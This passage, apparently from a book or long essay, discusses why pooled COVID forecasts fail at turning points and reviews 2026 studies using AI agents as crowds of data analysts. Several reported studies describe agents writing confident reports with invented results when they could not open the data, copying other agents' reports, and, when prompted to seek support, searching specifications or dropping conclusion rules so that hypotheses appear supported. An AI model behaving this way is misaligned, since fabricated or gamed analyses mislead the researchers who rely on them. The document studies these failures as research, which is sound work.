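Pooled forecasts are least accurate when people most want them. Cramer and colleagues found that models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, as did the pooled forecast. During some states' waves, its 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. Its worst four-week forecasts came in early December 2020, during the winter surge, and 15 of the 26 competing models did better that week.

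A weighted average of forecasts always falls within their range. If deaths are about to double from 1,000 to 2,000 a week and every model forecasts between 1,200 and 1,600, no weighting can bring the pooled forecast above 1,600. Only 7 of the 28 US models made explicit assumptions about changes in people's behaviour, and many extrapolated recent trends. The shared error is an underestimate while deaths rise and an overestimate while they fall, so an organiser who averaged it over a whole wave might find no bias.

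*Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response* describes a national forecast that pooled three models on average. The forecast performed worst during the first Omicron wave, even though this was the only period when all four teams contributed. The wave was hard to predict, so this doesn't show that the fourth model did any harm.

Giving more weight to models that called past turning points correctly could favor unreliable models. Cramer and colleagues warn that scoring only those weeks rewards models that predict dramatic changes all the time, including when nothing happens. Such a model would score well in December 2020 but raise false alarms for much of the rest of the year.

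### What repeated scoring makes possible

A hub can score one model on thousands of separate forecasts (up to 17,006 in the US evaluation), and new data arrive every week. A many-analyst study has one dataset and usually no known answer. The 29 football teams could compare their intervals with each other's but not with the truth, so nobody knows whether 95% intervals produced this way contain the true value 95% of the time. Researchers can use the hub's record to count how often the models' intervals contained the outcome. They can also see that the models are late at turning points, and calculate the correlation between the models' errors, which Clemen and Winkler's formula needs. The record isn't perfect, since states revise their death counts and sometimes report a backlog in a single week, but that is a much smaller problem than having no answer.

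Organisers of many-analyst studies could get part of this by giving each team a few simulated datasets along with the real one, then weighting the teams by their scores on the simulated data, as a hub does. But a team's skill on a simulated survey may not carry over to a real one. In the gene contest, the best methods on the simulated network were not the best on *E. coli* or yeast. Two or three simulated datasets would also be far too few to rank 30 teams.

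Simulated data are a more promising way to find errors that the teams share. One simulated scan exposed 41 false tracts that most submissions contained. For the marriage study, an organiser could simulate a survey in which marriage has no effect but poor health in early life reduces people's chances of marrying, leave early health out of the file, and see how many of the 16 teams report a link.

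## AI agents as analysts: cheap crowds and their common habits

Testing analysts on many simulated surveys would take hundreds of analyses, far more than volunteers will do. Organisers can now give this work to AI agents, which finish an analysis in about an hour for a few dollars. But the agents in a crowd may all be copies of one model, and copies have more in common than any two human teams do.

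### From data file to conclusion

An AI agent is a language model, a program that generates text piece by piece, connected to tools such as a file editor and a Python session. The organiser gives it a dataset, a question and instructions. The model writes a command, such as one to open the data file. The computer runs the command and adds the output to the text from which the model continues. By repeating this cycle, the agent lists the variables, cleans the data, fits a statistical model, corrects its code after errors, and writes a report with an estimate and a conclusion.

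Two copies of one model can analyze the data differently even with the same instructions, because the model picks each piece of text partly at random. If one copy drops the players without a skin-tone rating and another replaces the missing ratings with an average, their later steps will probably differ too.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, paid a median of $3.17 and waited 53 minutes for each agent to test six hypotheses about a financial market. They modelled their project on a study by Menkveld and colleagues, in which 164 human teams did about 27 person-years of work, worth $2.7 million at a salary of $100,000 a year. Agents need to be kept apart as much as people do. In trial runs, some agents found other agents' reports on the computer and copied them, so Gao and Xiao gave each one an isolated workspace.

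### Five ways to ask the same question

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used AI agents to run 4,946 analyses of three datasets. The first was the football data. The second came from a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and agents tested whether the assistance made coding tasks take longer. The third was a long-running series of American election surveys, and agents tested whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideological label more closely. Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand for each question, which the football organisers had not done.

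The study used four models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3) and varied the framing of the task.

| Framing | What the prompt told the agent | Runs screened out |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Be rigorous and transparent | 23% |
| Sceptical | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Enthusiastic | The hypothesis is true, and a journal manuscript depends on this analysis | 22% |
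| Search for support | Try many specifications and present the most supportive defensible one | 53% |
| Search at any cost | The same, with support as the overriding goal and no mention of this in the report | 57% |

The last column comes from an AI auditor. In pilot runs, some agents could not open the data but still wrote confident reports with invented results, so the reports alone could not be trusted. The auditor read the full record of each run, including the code and its output, and scored it on 13 points, such as whether it estimated the required quantity and whether the conclusion followed from the estimate. Bertran and colleagues kept the 3,303 runs (67%) that had at most minor faults and reported every required number.

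Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four analysts, was also the auditor. It screened out 18% of its own model's runs and between 26% and 48% of the other models' runs. Sonnet may have done better work, since many Qwen runs had plain faults such as using the wrong variable, but an auditor may also favour analyses that share its habits. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found no disagreement that would change the main results.

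Among the runs that passed the audit, agents still reached opposite conclusions about each hypothesis, and their estimates for television news ranged from negative to positive. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis differed between the sceptical framing and the most extreme search framing by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for the programming trial. Changing the model also shifted the results. The sceptical and enthusiastic prompts hardly changed the p-values, so nearly all the effect of prompting came from the instruction to search. The audit narrowed the gap between framings but did not close it, because an agent that tries many defensible analyses and reports the most favourable one can still pass.

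*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) identified which choices mattered in 204 of the football runs, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method of calculating standard errors, over which human teams had also divided, had the strongest link to the verdict. Together, the choices predicted about 29% of the variation in verdicts in runs held back for testing, but only 8% of the variation in the odds ratio. The agents' written reports mentioned about 64% of the decisions in their code, and those of 19 human teams about 53%, so anyone who screens reports without reading the code will miss many choices. The paper also reports that humans and agents faced largely the same decisions, but only 19 of the 223 scripts were human, too few to have changed the overall picture much.

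### One fund, 150 agents

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 100 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Claude Opus 4.6 analyse every trade and price quote from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. They calculated the share of the variation between agents that the most influential single choice explains. The estimates below are changes in per cent a year.

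| Feature | Median estimate | Interquartile range | Most influential choice | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Quoted trading cost | −6.21 | 0.43 | Logarithms or raw values | 88% |
| Realised trading cost | 4.75 | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility | 3.08 | 0.54 | Logarithms or raw values | 21% |
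| Price impact of trades | −10.31 | 10.34 | Which measure | 62% |

For four of the six features, the interquartile range of the agents' estimates was more than three times the typical standard error. Much of this spread comes from agents measuring different quantities. For example, the question "Did daily trading volume change over time?" does not define volume. The 90 agents that counted dollars found growth of about 6.1% a year, and the 60 that counted shares found a fall of about 4.6%. Both can be right, because the dollar value of trading also rises with the fund's price. Averaging all 150 estimates would give growth of about 1.8%, which is wrong for both dollars and shares.

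The agents' choices also depended on the model. To measure efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which shows how well one price movement predicts the next. Every Opus agent used the variance ratio, which compares price movements over short and long intervals. When Gao and Xiao ran 35 agents on OpenAI's Codex models, 34 measured volume in shares, so a vote on whether volume had grown would have depended on which company's agents the organiser used. None of the 150 Claude agents averaged percentage changes, the method behind many of the absurd figures in the human finance study. That may be a good habit, or the agents may simply have been following instructions to calculate an average change per year.

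Gao and Xiao then repeated the human project's feedback rounds. After written reviews from two AI evaluators, 42% of agents changed a measure, but the spread stayed almost the same. After the agents had seen the five top-rated reports, the interquartile range fell by 80% to 99% within the groups that converged on a measure. On the volume question, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Because every agent had seen the same five reports, a good argument in them should have moved agents in one direction. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were imitating. This makes copying a more plausible explanation for some of the convergence among the human finance teams, though people may respond to good papers differently.

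### Agents and people on the same data

Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, gave 158 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the same six questions as the human finance teams. The trading records were confidential, so the model received only a description of them. It wrote code, which the researchers ran on their computers, and revised the code if it failed. The spreads below are in percentage points a year.

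| Feature | Interquartile range, AI | Interquartile range, human | 10th to 90th percentile, AI | 10th to 90th percentile, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 4.2 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 27.3 |
| Trading cost, all market orders | 8.4 | 7.5 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| Clients' share of trading | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Trading cost, clients' orders | 5.9 | 5.9 | 16.2 | 27.1 |
| Market orders as a share of clients' orders | 4.1 | 0.8 | 120.2 | 2.5 |
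| Clients' trading revenue | 4.5 | 21.4 | 11.5 | 248.5 |

Huang and colleagues report that the AI runs were markedly less dispersed. The reduction is clear in the wider range, which was smaller for five of the six questions, but the interquartile range was smaller for only three. The agents mostly fitted a straight line over time and almost never used daily data, so they avoided the method that produced human estimates in the millions of per cent. Menkveld (2026), in a summary on his own website, calls this a benevolent difference because it removes a bias.

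The exception is one of the two simplest questions, about the share of clients' orders that were market orders. At least a tenth of the runs reported growth of 120% a year or more, probably because of errors in code the model wrote without seeing the data.

In comments on the paper, Donovan (2026) argues that the lower spread may be partly mechanical, since the paper compares repeated runs of one model with teams of different people. He adds that without a known answer, it is hard to tell whether the agents, the humans or a vague question caused a difference.

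The immigration data gave different results. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 runs each of Claude Code and Codex with 20 of the human teams. Codex used about as wide a range of methods as the humans, and Claude Code ran about three times as many models per analysis. Most estimates in all three groups were compatible with no effect (59% for humans, 61% for Codex and 77% for Claude Code). Whether agents are more uniform than people therefore depends on the task and the model.

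Alizadeh and colleagues also tried steering the agents through the prompt. Describing a researcher with anti-immigration views changed the agents' methods but not their average estimates or conclusions. Telling them to look for results that supported the hypothesis raised the share of Claude Code runs that declared it supported from 10% to 90%, while the estimates stayed essentially the same, because the agent had dropped the rule for turning estimates into a conclusion. Counting verdicts would therefore have reversed the answer, while averaging the estimates would have shown almost no change. Averaging is a weaker safeguard when the search for supportive results changes the estimates themselves, as it did in many of the runs that Bertran and colleagues' auditor rejected.

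### Rechecking published findings

Gao and Xiao concluded from their 150 agents that a large crowd mostly rediscovers the same few options. They therefore switched to a multiverse analysis, in which one agent lists the possible choices, another rates how defensible they are, a script runs the combinations, and a third agent checks the code. They tried this on ten published studies, at $28 to $96 per study, and the checking agent caught an invalid procedure that another agent had labelled a randomisation test.

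In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) applied this approach to 324 papers about 13 events, such as changes in trading rules, that affected some firms or investors more than others. Of the papers' main claims, 306 stated the direction of an effect. On average, 68% of the alternative analyses of a claim had the same sign as the published result, but only 25% also reached p < 0.10. For 23% of the claims, no alternative analysis met both criteria. In 50 cases, a single analytical choice determined whether the claim held.

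These figures probably overstate how fragile the papers are. The agents found the original data or code for only 20 papers, and had to rebuild nearly all the other datasets from databases that have since changed. They reproduced 42% of the main estimates. On average, 41% of analyses supported a claim if the agents had reproduced its main estimate, and 14% did if they had not, so part of the apparent fragility may come from the rebuilding. Among reproduced claims, the result held in 81% of cases with the paper's own specification, in 64% of analyses that differed from it in one choice, and in 47% of those that differed in three or more. Gao and Xiao caution that a true effect can lose significance under options that add noise, and that no study is likely to survive every defensible analysis.

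Medical findings looked more robust in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), by Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues. Their agents reproduced 77% of 2,190 claims from 20 papers based on a US cancer registry. For the 579 findings they fully reproduced, six AI analysts then looked for a defensible change to the analysis that would seriously weaken or reverse a conclusion. Four followed a set procedure with different models, and the other two were coding agents working freely.

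Of the 55 findings the analysts flagged, 41 were each flagged by only one analyst. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that different analysts notice different problems, but scattered false alarms would produce the same pattern. A co-author with medical expertise examined ten of the most serious cases and found that nine did not show an important change under a defensible alternative analysis. In one of these, the agent had added 3,974 records that changed which disease the study was about. The tenth, on whether melanoma in the nasal cavity was driving a rise in cases, needs further review.

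However, 14 findings received two or more flags, and only about four would have if the six analysts had placed their flags at random. Those findings may have real problems, or the analysts may have shared false alarms, since two of the models each served as two of the analysts. An expert review of the 14 would help to tell which, and would show whether agreement between AI analysts is useful as a filter.

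### What a hundred copies are worth

A model's habits behave like an error that all its copies share. The formula for the error of an average can be extended to M models and K runs in total:

b² + se² + h²/M + r²/K

Here h is the typical size of the error from one model's habits, and r is the typical size of the differences between runs of the same model. Suppose that b = 0, se = 0.15, h = 0.24 and r = 0.18. Together, h and r give the between-analyst spread of 0.30 used in earlier examples.

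| Crowd | Uncertainty |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.335 |
| 100 runs of one model | 0.284 |
| 25 runs of each of four models | 0.193 |
| 25 independent human teams | 0.162 |

The 100 copies are about as useful as 1.6 independent human teams working on the same data, and a thousand copies would be hardly more useful. Using different models helps far more than adding runs, but only if the models' habits differ. Habits that all the models share, perhaps because they learned from much the same textbooks and code, are part of b, which mixing these models cannot reduce.

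The prompt also contributes to b. In the immigration study, the human analysts' political views could partly cancel out because the teams disagreed. An AI crowd usually works from one organiser's instructions, so any slant in those instructions reaches every run. Errors in a shared data file also reach every run. *Inference after coding agents* (2026), which repeated an earlier experiment with 20 pro-immigration and 20 anti-immigration agents, found several mismatches in the file the original researchers had distributed.

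Agents may also have learned the published answer in training. Bertran and colleagues saw agents state the football result before opening the data file, and some reported the published numbers as their own. Huang and colleagues tested for this by giving GPT-5.2 the first halves of paragraphs from the human finance study. Its completions did not match the original text, but the researchers acknowledge that it may still have learned from the paper. Agents' agreement with a famous result is therefore weak evidence for it.

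Tests with known answers also give reason for caution. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, found that agents removed almost all the chatbot failures in which a script crashes or leaves out results, but only about half of the silent errors, in which the script runs but returns a wrong number. A median can withstand silent errors if they are scattered across a minority of runs, but not if most runs make the same one. Adding human help does not automatically solve the problem. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports that result for teams assessing the reproducibility of social science research.

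The strongest argument for AI crowds is that researchers can experiment on them. Neither the human finance project nor Gao and Xiao's version had a comparison group that went through the rounds without feedback. Running 50 more agents through one extra round costs about $150, while another 50 human teams would need months.

Because AI agents are cheap, an organiser can also measure their shared error, b, directly. At $3.17 an analysis, 100 agents could each analyse 50 simulated datasets for about $16,000. The organiser would know the true effect in each dataset, and no agent could have seen the answer in training. The average error across the datasets would give b for one mixture of models and one prompt, and the organiser could change either and measure again. The result would apply only to that crowd and to data like the simulated data, but no human many-analyst study has been able to measure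 b.
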